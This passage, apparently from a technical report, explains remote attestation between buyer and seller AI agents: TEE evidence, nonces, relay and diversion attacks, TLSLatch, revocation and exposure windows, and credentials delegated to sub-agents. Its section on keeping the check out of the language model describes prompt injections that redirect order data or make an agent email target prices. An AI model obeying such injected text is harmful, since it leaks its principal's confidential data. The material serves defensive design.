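The evidence did not cover the companies that ran the accounts. X and the email provider could presumably still have reset the passwords. The agent also sent its requests to a language model through OpenRouter, an outside service that the developers said they were trusting.

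The agent's sole control was also limited to seven days, after which the program printed the credentials to a log so that the developers could recover the account. The signature on the evidence remained valid, and only somebody who had read the code would know that the claim of sole control no longer held. The developers' write-up still has "TODO" in place of links to the evidence, the program image and the virtual machine image, although another link leads to the measurement.

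The seller's agent needs similar protection if it handles orders by email. If the seller's staff can log in to the agent's mailbox, they can read the buyer's target prices without going through the guardrail.

### Tracking machines by their keys

An AMD chip's certificate contains the same hardware identifier whoever asks for it, so two buyers who compare records could discover that two apparently unrelated sellers use the same server, or follow an agent as it moves between machines. AMD can also see which chip a verifier asks about, unless the verifier gets the certificate from the seller or a cache. Sokolov warns that stable identifiers allow such matching across organisations and recommends identifiers specific to one context. The matching mostly exposes infrastructure details when the agent belongs to a company, but if the agent runs on a private person's computer, it could expose what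 that person does.

The designers of the TPM faced this problem in the early 2000s. Their first solution was a privacy certificate authority, which checked the chip's permanent key and then certified a separate key for attestation. But the authority had to be available to take part in the process, and it could collude with a verifier to reveal a chip's identity.

Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), introduced in 2004, removes the need to trust the authority with the chip's identity. In the *join* step, an issuer checks that the chip is genuine and gives it a credential for a secret number *f* that only the chip holds. In the *sign* step, the chip uses a zero-knowledge proof to show a verifier that it has a valid credential without revealing the credential or *f*.

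The chip and the verifier can also choose how much tracking to allow. They agree on a label *b*, and the chip computes a pseudonym:

*N* = H(*b*)^*f*

H turns the label *b* into an element of a mathematical group in which nobody knows a feasible way to recover *f* from *N*. If a buyer always uses its own name as *b*, it sees the same *N* whenever a machine returns and can recognise it. Another buyer uses a different label and sees an unrelated pseudonym, so the two cannot match their records. If somebody extracts *f* from a chip and publishes it, verifiers can compute *N* themselves and reject that chip.

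Such schemes have proved difficult to design. Researchers found the first one insecure and had to repair it, and at least one later scheme was also insecure. The TPM 2.0 standard includes a version of DAA, and Intel built a related scheme called EPID into earlier products. TDX uses ordinary elliptic-curve signatures instead.

Anonymity also conflicts with proof of custody, since TEE Anchor depends on the identifier that DAA hides. AMD's VLEK is a compromise. Its certificate names the cloud company instead of the individual chip, so the buyer learns who has custody of the server but not necessarily which server it is.

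### Preparing the signatures for quantum computers

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the signatures in all of these chains. AMD uses 4,096-bit RSA for its root and intermediate keys and the elliptic curve P-384 for the chip's key. AWS also signs with P-384, and Intel's TDX evidence uses the smaller curve P-256. An attacker who could compute the private root key for an AMD product line from its public key could forge evidence for any chip in that line.

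The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 are a reason to prepare a replacement for RSA and elliptic-curve attestation sooner, and both companies moved up the migration of their own systems to the first half of 2027. The companies named no algorithms, so the announcement doesn't show that either method is broken.

The National Security Agency's list of approved algorithms, CNSA 2.0, suggests what the replacement would look like. A presentation by Stern (2026) lists ML-DSA-87 for general signatures, LMS or XMSS for signing firmware, and ML-KEM-1024 for agreeing on encryption keys. It also includes SHA-384, so platforms that already measure programs with SHA-384 only need to change how they sign the result.

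Fitting the new signatures into existing formats will take work. A P-384 signature on a Nitro document is 96 bytes, while an ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes. The AWS format allows only 1,024 bytes for a whole certificate, and an ML-DSA-87 public key alone is 2,592 bytes, so AWS will have to change the format if it adopts ML-DSA-87.

Changing the buyer's encryption is more urgent than changing the signatures. An eavesdropper can record encrypted order data now and decrypt it years later, whereas a forged signature mostly matters if the attacker can make it before the buyer's check. Evidence that an auditor keeps for years is an exception. Encryption is also easier to change, because the program inside the TEE can create an ML-KEM key without new hardware. The 1,568-byte public key is too long for Nitro's public-key field, but the program can put the key's hash in the evidence and send the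 key separately.

ML-DSA and ML-KEM both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on these problems. Independent reviewers concluded that, at the sizes in the current standards, the attack needs substantially more computation than previously known attacks, according to Eurasia Review's *The NSA's Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys* (2026). The US standards agency, NIST, reaffirmed its confidence in both standards on December 3.

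Chips already in service are the hardest part to migrate. AMD's specification ties the public half of its root key to each device and defines only RSA and elliptic-curve keys, so changing the root key may require new processors. Under US policy, new commercial equipment for national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* adds that older systems that cannot run these algorithms are due to be phased out by 2030.

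Those deadlines don't bind ordinary sellers. Amazon is among eight technology companies that jointly endorsed a faster transition, while AMD and Intel are not. The endorsement is general and doesn't set a date for replacing Nitro's signing keys. A buyer that expects to rely on attestation into the 2030s should ask its suppliers when their attestation keys will change, not just their websites.

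## Running the check between two agents

Once the buyer's agent has its reference values and trust anchors, it can run the check. Suppose the seller's gateway runs in a TEE on an AMD processor, the buyer runs its own verifier, and the two agents communicate over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The exchange then has six steps:

1. *Challenge.* The buyer's agent connects to the seller's agent and sends *n*, a random 32-byte nonce.
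2. *Evidence.* The gateway computes *d* = Hash(*n*, *Y*, *c*). *Y* is a public key that the gateway created inside the TEE for this connection, and *c* is the hash of its own code, policy and configuration. The processor signs *d* together with the launch measurement, and the gateway sends the signed report with the certificates that support it.
3. *Appraisal.* The verifier checks the signature, the certificates and the custody endorsement, and compares the launch measurement and *c* with its reference values. It then recomputes *d* from its own copy of *n* and the key *Y* that the buyer's end of the connection is using.
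4. *Verdict.* The verifier issues an attestation result. The buyer's agent compares it with the buyer's own rules, for example that the gateway must be in enforcing mode.
5. *Opening the channel.* If the result satisfies those rules, a program on the buyer's side lets the connection carry data. Otherwise it closes the connection.
6. *Release.* The buyer's agent sends the order data, encrypted so that only a program with the private half of *Y* can read it.

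The nonce shows that the processor signed the evidence during this exchange. The IETF's RFC 9334 describes two alternatives. In the first, the seller's machine includes a signed timestamp, but many TEEs have no clock inside the protected area, and the operator could change a clock outside it. In the second, a separate service regularly sends both sides a new identifier, and the verifier accepts evidence that contains the latest one. The verifier then doesn't have to remember a nonce for each exchange, but an attacker who delays the identifiers can make old evidence look new. A nonce requires neither a clock nor another service, so it suits two agents that have never dealt with each other.

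### Who contacts the verifier

The exchange above follows the background-check model, which Cohere uses on AMD processors. In the passport model, which Cohere uses on Intel processors, the seller's agent would obtain a verdict in advance and show it to each buyer.

| | Passport | Background check |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier | The seller, from those the buyer accepts | The buyer |
| What the buyer receives | A signed verdict | The evidence, and then a verdict |
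| Age of the evidence | The seller can reuse a verdict until it expires | New evidence for each nonce |
| Work for the verifier | One appraisal can serve many buyers | One appraisal for each check |
| If the verifier is unavailable | A stored verdict still works for a while | The check fails |

The passport model is less work for a seller with thousands of customers. It is also simpler for the buyer, whose agent has to handle only one format of verdict instead of every chip maker's format of evidence. But if a verdict specifies no key and no intended recipient, anyone who obtains a copy can present it. The buyer's agent should therefore accept a verdict only if it specifies a key that the other side can prove it has.

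A buyer with confidential data to send is better off with a background check, because the buyer then chooses both the verifier and the nonce. It can also run the verifier on its own machine, without an outside service. A buyer can combine the two models by completing a background check and giving the verdict to the seller to show to others.

### Relaying the challenge to an honest machine

The exchange fails if the seller's evidence is fresh but does not cover *Y*. Suppose the gateway hashes only *n* and *c*. A dishonest seller can then run the approved gateway, unmodified, in a reputable data centre, and put an ordinary server at the address that buyers connect to:

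1. The buyer's agent sends *n* to the ordinary server, which forwards it to the gateway.
2. The gateway returns genuine evidence that contains *n*, and the ordinary server passes it back.
3. The signature, nonce, measurement and custody endorsement are all correct, so the buyer's agent sends the order data to the ordinary server.
4. The ordinary server copies the data, forwards it to the gateway and returns the gateway's reply.

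The buyer gets the right answer and has no reason to suspect anything. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this an endpoint-substitution relay in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. An outsider would normally need to steal the key behind the service's TLS certificate to carry it out. The seller already has that key, so the certificate doesn't protect the buyer from the seller.

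Gu and colleagues identify two ways to carry out such a relay. The attacker can use a live TEE that passes the buyer's checks, as in the example, or copy the private key that the evidence covers, install it on an ordinary server and decrypt the data there. How hard the key is to copy depends on which key the evidence covers.

### Tying the evidence to the connection

Attested TLS designs tie evidence to a TLS connection. The best known, RA-TLS, puts the evidence in an extra field of the TLS certificate (Sasaki, Ishikawa et al., *PRA-TLS*, 2026). The evidence covers the certificate's key, so the client checks the program and sets up encryption in one procedure.

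RA-TLS is safe only if nobody outside the TEE has a copy of that key. The table, based on Gu and colleagues' comparison, shows how other designs reduce this risk.

| Design | Key that the evidence covers | How long a stolen key is useful |
|---|---|---|
| RA-TLS with an ordinary company certificate | The key that also identifies the company | Until the company replaces it |
| HTTPA and Apple's Private Cloud Compute | A separate decryption key inside the TEE | Until the next scheduled replacement |
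| TLS+RA | The server's temporary key for this connection | One connection |
| TLSLatch | The server's temporary key for this connection | One connection |

HTTPA encrypts the data a second time, and TLS+RA requires changes to the software that implements TLS. TLSLatch, which Gu and colleagues published in September 2026, avoids both.

TLSLatch relies on the way a TLS connection starts. The client chooses a secret number *x* and sends *X* = *g*ˣ, and the server chooses *y* and sends *Y* = *g*ʸ. Each can then compute *g*ˣʸ, from which both derive the encryption keys, but an eavesdropper who sees only *X* and *Y* cannot. A program on the server, the observer, watches for *Y* as it leaves and obtains evidence that contains

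*b* = H(server role, group, *Y*)

Both sides do their calculations in the same mathematical group. The client calculates *b* from the *Y* it received and compares the two values. Meanwhile, a gate in the client's operating system holds back all outgoing data after the first message. If the evidence passes, the gate releases the data and stops handling the connection; otherwise, it discards the data.

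Under this design, the ordinary server in the relay can either send the buyer its own key *Y*′ or forward the gateway's *Y*. If it sends *Y*′, the comparison fails because the gateway's evidence covers *Y*. If it forwards *Y*, it can't decrypt the order because it doesn't have *y*. It also can't get the observer to attest to *Y*′, because the observer only accepts keys that it observed leaving through an active connection on its own machine. TLS software normally creates a new *Y* for every full handshake, so *Y* also serves much of the nonce's purpose.

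The argument depends on the software inside the TEE. The approved operating system and TLS library have to create *y* properly and keep it secret, so the buyer's reference value must cover them as well as the observer. The gateway's code must also not reveal the decrypted order to anyone outside.

Gu and colleagues tested TLSLatch on a server with Hygon CSV, a Chinese technology similar to SEV-SNP. A 1-kilobyte request on a new connection took 2.89 to 5.84 milliseconds longer than with ordinary TLS, depending on the client's operating system. For 64 megabytes, the whole transfer took 4.6% longer on Linux, 1.7% on Windows and 0.4% on macOS. These delays are negligible for an agent whose model takes seconds to answer.

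The overhead would affect a busy seller more. The processor produces reports one at a time, taking about 3.4 milliseconds each, which limits the server to roughly 300 new connections a second. With 64 requests in progress at once, TLSLatch handled 271 a second, compared with roughly 3,100 for ordinary TLS. Agents that keep a connection open run the check only once, because later requests on the same connection rely on it.

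A batch mode restores 94% of the ordinary speed by covering many connections with one report, but the confirmation arrives more than four seconds after the earliest connection in the batch, when the client has already sent its data. So the buyer should not use batch mode for order data. The buyer also has to disable TLS features that resume an earlier connection or send data with the first message, because the security argument doesn't cover them.

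A relay can also take place within the seller's own system. If only the gateway is in a TEE, a modified agent outside it can call the genuine gateway, and the gateway's evidence will still be valid. In Sasaki and colleagues' PRA-TLS, a measured background program hashes the calling application and passes this evidence to the TEE. The program and the TEE protect the exchange with a key that the processor will derive only on the same machine, so PRA-TLS can reject evidence about an honest copy of the application running elsewhere. This works only if nobody alters the operating system's kernel after start-up, which is a large assumption when the seller runs the machine.

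### Diversion to an identical machine

In a diversion attack, an attacker steers the buyer's connection to a different TEE that runs the same software. That TEE produces its own evidence, correctly tied to the connection, and its measurement matches because the software is identical. Binding evidence to *Y* therefore doesn't stop a diversion, though it does stop a relay, in which one machine passes off another's evidence as its own.

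Sakurai argues that a diversion is dangerous only if the second machine is somewhere an attacker can tamper with it, since any TEE with an approved measurement is otherwise equally trustworthy. On this view, a custody endorsement is a sufficient defence. It would also make relays harder, because copying a key out of a well-designed TEE usually requires physical access.

This is too optimistic for the order example. If the gateway is public software, the seller's competitor can run an identical copy in the same data centre, and an order diverted there reaches the competitor's staff and tools. The buyer's agent therefore also needs the ordinary TLS certificate to confirm that the gateway belongs to this seller. Gu and colleagues keep the certificate check separate from the attestation check so that an outsider who defeats one still has to defeat the other.

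### When both agents have to prove something

The seller may also want evidence about the buyer's agent, for instance before sending it a confidential price list. One agent has to show its evidence first, and RFC 9334 notes that this evidence must be safe to show to a stranger.

*InterSAGE*, a proposed set of security protocols for agents (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), sets out one such exchange. Each agent has an identity card, signed by a registry, that contains its public key and the most it may ever do. A program called the kernel, which is separate from the operating system's kernel, holds the agent's private key. If the buyer's agent makes the request, its side goes first:

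1. The buyer's kernel checks both identity cards against the registry.
2. It creates a nonce that is valid for 60 seconds, signs it and sends it to the seller's kernel.
3. The seller's kernel checks the signature, then creates, signs and returns a nonce of its own.
4. The buyer's kernel checks that signature.
5. Each kernel issues a token that lists what the agents may do in this session.

The permissions in the token are an intersection:

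*S*_session = *S*_policy ∩ *S*_buyer ∩ *S*_seller

Suppose the buyer's card permits quotes, orders and delivery tracking, and the seller's permits quotes, orders and refunds. Both permit quotes and orders, but if the seller's policy allows new customers only quotes, the session is limited to quotes. A mistake in the seller's policy can't add a permission that either card lacks. But agents often work together because one can do something the other can't, and a strict intersection removes those abilities. In this example, the seller's agent couldn't issue a refund in any session with this buyer.

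The mediator that the agents have to trust depends on where they run. If they share a host, one kernel mediates for both. If they run on different hosts, they can use a Trusted Attestation Service, which relays the challenges and issues the tokens while each agent's private key stays with its own kernel. The buyer shouldn't accept a service run by the seller, since it could issue a token without doing the checks. The two kernels can also communicate directly, which is slower but requires no mediator. Every arrangement depends on the registry, because a dishonest registry operator could sign a card for anyone.

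The exchange, as Zou and colleagues describe it, has two weaknesses. Each kernel signs only its own nonce, so nothing ties the seller's reply to a particular challenge. Someone could record a signed nonce and replay it in a later session, and the signature has no timestamp to reveal its age. The kernels also derive a shared secret by hashing the nonces and signatures they exchange, so anyone who can read those messages can compute it. Each signature should cover both nonces, both identities and the connection's keys.

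InterSAGE also establishes less about the running software than the term "mutual attestation" suggests. The registry checks the hash of an agent's code when it issues the card, but the session shows only that each side still has the right key. *InterSAGE* treats a TEE as the strongest of three options for storing that key. It is a positioning paper and includes no performance tests.

In TLSLatch's mutual mode, the client also sends evidence about its own key *X*, and the server checks it. The server's evidence then covers both *Y* and the client's value, so neither side's evidence can be reused in another session. A small request took 8.88 milliseconds in this mode, compared with 6.10 when only the server proved itself and 2.19 with ordinary TLS. The agents could use this exchange to check each other's software and a rule like InterSAGE's to set the permissions.

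### Requests for evidence that extract secrets

The agent that attests first takes a risk, because the other side may only want the evidence. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth and Tschofenig, 2026) describes "coercive uses" of attestation, in which a malicious verifier or relying party demands information the attester would not otherwise disclose. *RATS Privacy Framework*, a set of IETF meeting slides by Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann, gives the example of an attacker who asks a device for its firmware version and looks up the known flaws in that version. After breaking in, the attacker asks again to confirm that the attack worked.

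A fake buyer could do the same to the seller. It could ask for evidence, learn which security updates the server lacks, and never place an order. A real customer could also misuse the evidence, for instance by refusing to deal with agents that run on a particular company's hardware.

The IETF draft by Ounsworth and Tschofenig proposes several defences:

- The seller's agent keeps a list of verifiers it trusts and of the claims each may see. The slides point out that the existing architecture has no such concept of permission to view a claim.
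- It encrypts sensitive evidence for the chosen verifier, so a buyer that forwards the evidence cannot read it. The encryption should also cover the nonce, so that nobody can reuse the message in another exchange.
- The verifier tells the buyer as little as possible, such as "baseline satisfied" instead of a list of software versions.
- A zero-knowledge proof can show that the firmware is at least a required version without revealing which version it is.

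These defences conflict with the buyer running its own verifier, which has to see the evidence in detail. If the seller refuses to share that detail, the two can agree on an independent verifier. The buyer supplies the nonce, the seller encrypts its evidence for that verifier, and the buyer receives a short verdict. The buyer then has to trust one more party, and it should specify in advance which reference values the verifier must use.

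### Reading the verdict

A verdict may contain more than "pass" or "fail". Attestation Results for Secure Interactions (AR4SI), a draft IETF format, uses a separate number for each aspect of the attester, such as its executable programs. The numbers fall into four tiers: none, affirming, warning and contraindicated. "Contraindicated" means that the relying party should not trust the system.

Sokolov tested how a real verifier uses the scale by running Project Veraison's open-source verifier on evidence from a software TPM. The tests therefore cover the verifier's logic, not hardware security.

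| Evidence | Value for executables | Values for other aspects | Overall status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 (affirming) | 0 | Affirming |
| Correctly signed, but the measurement differed from the reference value | 33 (warning) | 0 | Contraindicated |
| One byte of the signed data altered | 99 | 99 | Contraindicated |

A buyer's agent could easily misread these results. In the mismatch test, the verifier rejected the system overall but put the executables only in the warning tier, so an agent that read just the executables value and tolerated warnings would have sent its data to an unapproved program. A value of 0 is not a pass, because it means the verifier reached no conclusion. An "affirming" status can therefore rest on a single aspect, so the buyer's rules should name every aspect that needs an affirming value.

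Sokolov also found that the verifier's TPM module never compared the nonce in the evidence with the one for the session. He did not try a replay, but old evidence with a valid signature and a matching measurement could have received an affirming verdict. To fix this, the module should extract the nonce and the verifier's policy should reject a mismatch. If the verifier can't do this, the buyer's program has to compare the nonces and stop if they differ. Anyone setting up a verifier should test that it rejects old evidence.

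Even after an affirming verdict, the buyer must still decide, under its own policy, whether the seller may have the data. Sokolov keeps this decision separate from the verdict and allows three outcomes, "authorised", "unauthorised" and "indeterminate". The buyer's agent also has to confirm at the moment of release that the verdict has not expired.

### Keeping the check out of the language model

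Ordinary code should carry out every step of the check, because a language model can output "the signature is valid" without having computed anything, and it may miss a wrong digit in a 96-digit hash. The text that the buyer's model reads from the seller's agent could also contain a prompt injection (an instruction disguised as data), such as a message that the seller's TEE is down for maintenance and that the buyer should send the order to another address.

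Zou and colleagues handle this case by assuming that an attacker may control everything the model does. The kernel holds the keys and signs on the agent's behalf, and the model can request a signature but never sees the keys. The buyer can divide the whole exchange in the same way. Its model may ask to contact a seller and read the verdict, but a separate program chooses the nonce, runs the verifier and applies the buyer's rules. That program also controls the gate and keeps it closed if any step fails or returns no answer.

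The gate has to cover every route by which order data can leave. If the buyer's agent also has an email tool, a prompt injection could make it email the target prices, bypassing the program that guards the TLS connection.

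## Revoking keys, machines and policy versions

An affirming verdict describes the seller's system at the time of the check. Afterwards, a thief may copy the server's signing key, researchers may find a flaw in the firmware, or the seller may replace its policy. The buyer's agent needs to learn of any of these events before it sends its next order.

| What has gone wrong | Who can withdraw trust | How the buyer's verifier finds out |
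|---|---|---|
| A thief has a machine's signing key | The chip maker, or the data-centre company that vouched for the machine | Their revocation lists |
| The firmware has a flaw | The chip maker | New signed data on which firmware versions are current |
| A build of the gateway is faulty | Whoever approved its reference value | A new set of reference values |
| A newer policy has replaced the old one | The buyer, once the seller publishes the replacement | A new reference value and a higher minimum version |
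| The auditor no longer stands by an approval | The auditor | The auditor's revocation list, or a later signed statement |
| A thief has the verifier's signing key | The buyer, or the publisher of its trust list | A change to the buyer's settings, or a new trust list |

The last two rows need extra care. An auditor cannot delete an approval from a transparency log, so the old inclusion proof stays valid and the buyer has to check for a later withdrawal. Someone who steals a verifier's key can sign new verdicts with any date, so expiry times give no protection. The buyer has to remove that key from its trust anchors.

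### Revocation lists

A certificate revocation list contains the serial numbers of certificates the issuer has withdrawn. The issuer signs the list and states when the next one is due. Birkholz and colleagues make verifiers and relying parties responsible for checking the certificate chain for revoked certificates.

A verifier usually works from a stored copy of the revocation lists. In its guide, Intel forbids production systems from requesting new copies of its lists and other verification data for each check, and sets the data to expire 30 days after download. A verifier that refreshes its copy only when it expires could miss a revocation for almost 30 days. The guide's sample list for Intel's root certificate authority is valid for a year.

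The chip maker also has to learn about the theft and act on it. After the TEE.fail attack, a user named Elod asked on Intel's forum how long it would take before verifiers rejected evidence signed with a stolen key (*How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*). Nobody had replied by November 2025. A data-centre company can act sooner by revoking its own custody certificate, and Sakurai found that checking a list of revoked certificates adds at most about a millisecond.

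Resetting an Intel server's identity invalidates endorsements of the old identity, according to *Physical integrity*. But a thief can still present the old key with its old endorsement, which may not expire for years. The owner should therefore reset the machine and revoke the old endorsement.

### Firmware status and TCB recovery

Revoking a certificate for every server with a firmware flaw would disable most of a chip maker's products at once. Intel instead publishes signed data about which versions are current. It calls the process TCB recovery, after the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the evidence to be reliable. Intel aims to carry one out twice a year:

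1. Intel releases a fix and new verification data.
2. The server's operator installs the fix. According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, some fixes can load while the machine is running, but others need new start-up firmware from the manufacturer and a restart.
3. If the start-up firmware has changed, the operator registers the machine with Intel again and obtains a new certificate for its key.
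4. Verifiers download the new data and compare it with the versions in the machine's evidence.

The comparison produces a status, the best of which is "UpToDate". "OutOfDate" means the machine lacks a fix. Intel has other statuses for fully patched machines that may still be exposed. "ConfigurationNeeded" can mean the operator has left on a risky processor feature, such as hyper-threading. "SWHardeningNeeded" means the program inside the TEE needs protections of its own, but Intel's data doesn't show whether it has them. The buyer can check the program's source code for these protections and accept only measurements of versions that include them.

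An "UpToDate" rating also depends on which data the verifier uses. Intel offers new data immediately to verifiers that request the "early" version, but the default, "standard", lags by 12 months. For example, Intel released fixes for out-of-bounds read and write flaws in TDX on February 10, 2026, but the default data will not require them until February 10, 2027. Until then, a verifier with default settings can rate a server without the fixes "UpToDate", even though the flaws are publicly known. Intel allows this grace period because immediate enforcement could cut off a large share of users whose machines have not been updated yet.

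Because of the delay, a dishonest operator could supply an old version of the data and put off security updates for a year without the customer noticing. *Act now* (Beekman, 2025) explains that several versions were valid at once and that a verifier relying only on Intel's root certificate could not tell them apart. Beekman works for Fortanix, which reported the problem to Intel in September 2024. By spring 2025 Intel was publishing signed evaluation numbers, which rise with each recovery. The buyer's verifier should set a minimum number, and *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* (Scott_R_Intel) explains how to request the data for a particular number.

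A buyer that receives only a verdict needs the verifier to report which data it used. Tokens from Intel's own service include the status, a date for the platform's TCB and any relevant security advisories, so the buyer's agent can reject a status based on an old date.

Faulty status data can also exclude honest sellers. *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* (Scott_R_Intel) reports that in 2025 Intel's early data wrongly required a start-up firmware update for some machines that needed only a simpler update. The verifier's software needs maintenance too. In August 2026, Intel disclosed a flaw that could cause its library for checking evidence to omit details customers need to judge a platform's security (Intel, 2026).

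### Expiring verdicts and repeated checks

A short-lived verdict limits the damage from a revocation that the buyer has not heard about. If the buyer's and verifier's clocks may disagree, the buyer's agent can start a timer when it sends the nonce and stop using the verdict once the timer reaches the stated lifetime. The verifier issues the verdict after the agent sends the nonce, so the timer runs out before the verdict expires.

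Epoch identifiers are regularly changing values that can replace nonces, and they can invalidate many verdicts at once. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, the seller obtains a verdict during one epoch and presents it in the next. The buyer accepts the verdict only if the buyer's rules still allow the previous identifier. Numbering the identifiers would let the buyer notice if an attacker dropped or reordered them, but not if the attacker only delayed them.

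An open connection can outlast any of these limits. If the buyer's agent checks the seller only when it connects, it may still be sending orders on Friday based on a check from Monday. It can repeat the check on a schedule or before each consequential action, which for this buyer means before sending order data but not before reading a public price list.

Scheduled checks can put a heavy load on a busy seller's server. With 10,000 open connections, each checked every minute, the server would need to produce 167 hardware reports a second, more than half the capacity of the server that Gu and colleagues tested. Checking before each order requires fewer reports if orders are rare, but delays every order by a few milliseconds.

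Repeated attestation detects changes that appear in the evidence, such as a new policy hash. It does not detect a stolen machine key, because the thief can sign a correct-looking answer to every new nonce. The verifier needs a fresh revocation list to detect that. The gateway also has to hash the policy files again for each report, because a new signature over hashes taken at start-up will not reveal later edits.

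### Preventing a return to an old version

An old version of a program or policy may have a known flaw but still carry a valid signature. Intel's processors guard against this with security version numbers. When someone loads new microcode, the processor rejects it if its number is lower than the current one.

The buyer needs a similar rule for policies. Suppose version 6 of the seller's policy allowed the agent to share orders with delivery companies, and version 7 forbids it. If the seller loads version 6 again and the buyer's verifier still has the hash of version 6 on its approved list, the check will pass. The buyer can prevent this by deleting the old hash. If the buyer accepts any policy that its auditor has signed, it should also set a minimum version of 7. The version number has to be inside the hashed files, or the seller could relabel version 6 as version 8.

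The verifier should store these minimums where the seller cannot reset them. Raising them too soon locks out honest sellers who are still updating, so the buyer should announce the date in advance.

### Calculating the exposure window

Suppose a thief copies a server's attestation key. The longest time for which the buyer might accept forged evidence is the sum of four delays:

*W* = *T*_discover + *T*_revoke + *T*_list + *T*_verdict

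*T*_discover is the time before someone notices the theft, and *T*_revoke is the time the issuer takes to act. *T*_list is the interval at which the verifier refreshes its list, and *T*_verdict is how long a verdict issued just before the refresh remains valid afterwards. The numbers below are invented for illustration, except for the 30 days, which is Intel's current limit for stored data.

| Delay | Slow | Fast | How to shorten it | Cost |
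|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T*_discover | 10 days | 3 days | Inspect the servers more often and look for one machine's identifier in unexpected places | Staff time, and logs that reveal who deals with whom |
| *T*_revoke | 2 days | 4 hours | Let the data-centre company revoke its own certificate at any hour | A false alarm takes an honest seller offline |
| *T*_list | 30 days | 1 hour | Download the list every hour | Checks stop if the list's server is down for more than an hour |
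| *T*_verdict | 1 day | 5 minutes | Issue shorter verdicts | More appraisals and delay, and a verifier outage stops trade within minutes |
| *W* | 43 days | 3 days, 5 hours and 5 minutes | | |

Shortening the verdicts alone cuts the slow total only from 43 days to about 42. Refreshing the list every hour cuts it to about 13 days, so the buyer should do that first. In the fast column, discovery accounts for 93% of the window, and the buyer gains almost nothing from verdicts shorter than five minutes. If a connection outlasts a verdict and the agent doesn't check again, the length of the connection replaces *T*_verdict.

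For a firmware flaw, the choice of Intel's data can matter more than everything else in the table. The default adds 12 months after public disclosure, and a stored copy can add another 30 days.

The buyer could almost eliminate *T*_list by asking the issuer about the seller's certificate before every order. This adds a network request to each order and reveals to the issuer which machine the buyer is dealing with. Downloading the whole list avoids that disclosure. In either case, the buyer's agent should withhold the order if it cannot get a current answer. Otherwise, an attacker could defeat revocation by blocking the request.

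Revocation protects only later orders, so the buyer should keep the evidence for each order it sends. When the buyer learns of a theft, it can find out which orders went to the affected machine and, for example, change the target prices that may have leaked.

### Evidence that anyone can check offline

A verifier with no network connection can confirm that a signature is valid, but it can't tell whether the issuer has since withdrawn the key. The signature on TEE_HEE's evidence, for example, stayed valid after the agent had given up sole control of its accounts. Sokolov writes that an old record can remain cryptographically valid without authorising anyone to repeat the action it records.

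The seller can attach a recent statement, signed by the issuer, that its certificate was still good at a given time. Web servers have long done this for TLS certificates, a practice called OCSP stapling. The buyer doesn't have to contact the issuer, so the issuer learns nothing about the buyer. But the seller will choose the most favourable statement that is still valid, as in the problem Beekman describes, so the buyer has to set its own maximum age. With a one-hour limit, a buyer checking offline could still accept a certificate for up to an hour after it is revoked.

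Designers of agent credentials face the same choice. *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) devotes a section to the trade-off between offline verification and the delay before a revocation takes effect. *Agent Identity Protocol* (Singla, 2026) provides for both a revocation list and notices that a registry pushes to its users. Notices can arrive much sooner than the next list, but an agent that receives none cannot tell whether nothing has been revoked or someone has blocked the notices, so it needs a regular signed message even when there is no news.

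### Authority already passed to sub-agents

Suppose the seller's agent gives a sub-agent permission to arrange deliveries, and the seller then revokes the main agent's credential. If the sub-agent has a separate token with its own expiry date, it can carry on. *Authorization revocation* (2026) points out that the usual method for withdrawing tokens in OAuth, a widely used standard for authorising software, works on individual tokens, which is a poor fit for chains of agents. If the main agent has three sub-agents and each of those has three more, someone has to find and revoke 12 tokens as well as the original.

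One partial remedy is to prevent a child credential from outliving its parent. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (2026) and the InterSAGE design by Zou and colleagues both have this rule. But the rule uses the parent's original expiry time. If the seller revokes the parent's credential eight hours before then, the sub-agent's credential may remain valid for those eight hours.

InterSAGE therefore also checks the chain of credentials from each child agent through its parent to the registry, so revoking the parent makes verification fail for every descendant. The revocation takes effect only when the other side consults the registry, although Zou and colleagues call it instant. They suggest that agents store credentials locally to save time, but leave to future work the notices that would keep those copies current. If agents relied on copies up to an hour old, a revoked sub-agent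 could keep starting new sessions for up to an hour.

The abstract of *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifiable record of each delegation, for auditing and limiting privileges, but does not mention revocation. Such a record would still help, because a buyer could see every ancestor of a sub-agent and check whether any had been revoked.

In the software that Nguyen and Husain released, each organisation keeps its own revocation list and has no built-in way to send revocations to others. Their simulation tested only the revocation of a whole partner organisation. Adding the certificate and revocation checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 37% to 93%, and four of the five remaining trials counted as failures only because the judging models returned no verdict. The simulation ran in a single process, so it could not measure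 how long a revocation would take to reach other organisations. It also checked an agent's configuration only where a request first entered the federation, so a sub-agent further along could have been running any configuration.

Until these designs mature, the buyer can require short-lived credentials throughout a chain and have its own verifier check each ancestor before any order data goes to a sub-agent. The buyer should also assume that a sub-agent keeps any data it received before the revocation.

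### Approving an honest update

When the seller fixes a bug in its gateway, the measurement changes just as it would if someone had tampered with the code. The buyer's agent will reject the new version until somebody approves it, and that should not be the seller. An orderly update could go as follows:

1. The seller publishes the new source code and its expected measurement before installing it.
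2. A reviewer whom the buyer trusts reads the changes, rebuilds the program and confirms the measurement.
3. The reviewer signs the new reference value, with a version number and a starting date.
4. The buyer's verifier accepts both versions while the seller updates its servers.
5. On an announced date, the verifier raises its minimum version and rejects the old one.

Step 4 lets trade continue but also keeps the old version in use for longer. An extra week may be reasonable if the update is cosmetic, but not if it fixes a guardrail that fails to block emails to competitors.

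Current agent designs provide little support for approval. InterSAGE's credential lifecycle covers issuing, using, rotating and revoking an identity card, but has no stage for approving a new build. In Nguyen and Husain's package, the receiving organisation can see that an approved value has changed, but only the calling organisation decides whether to approve the change.

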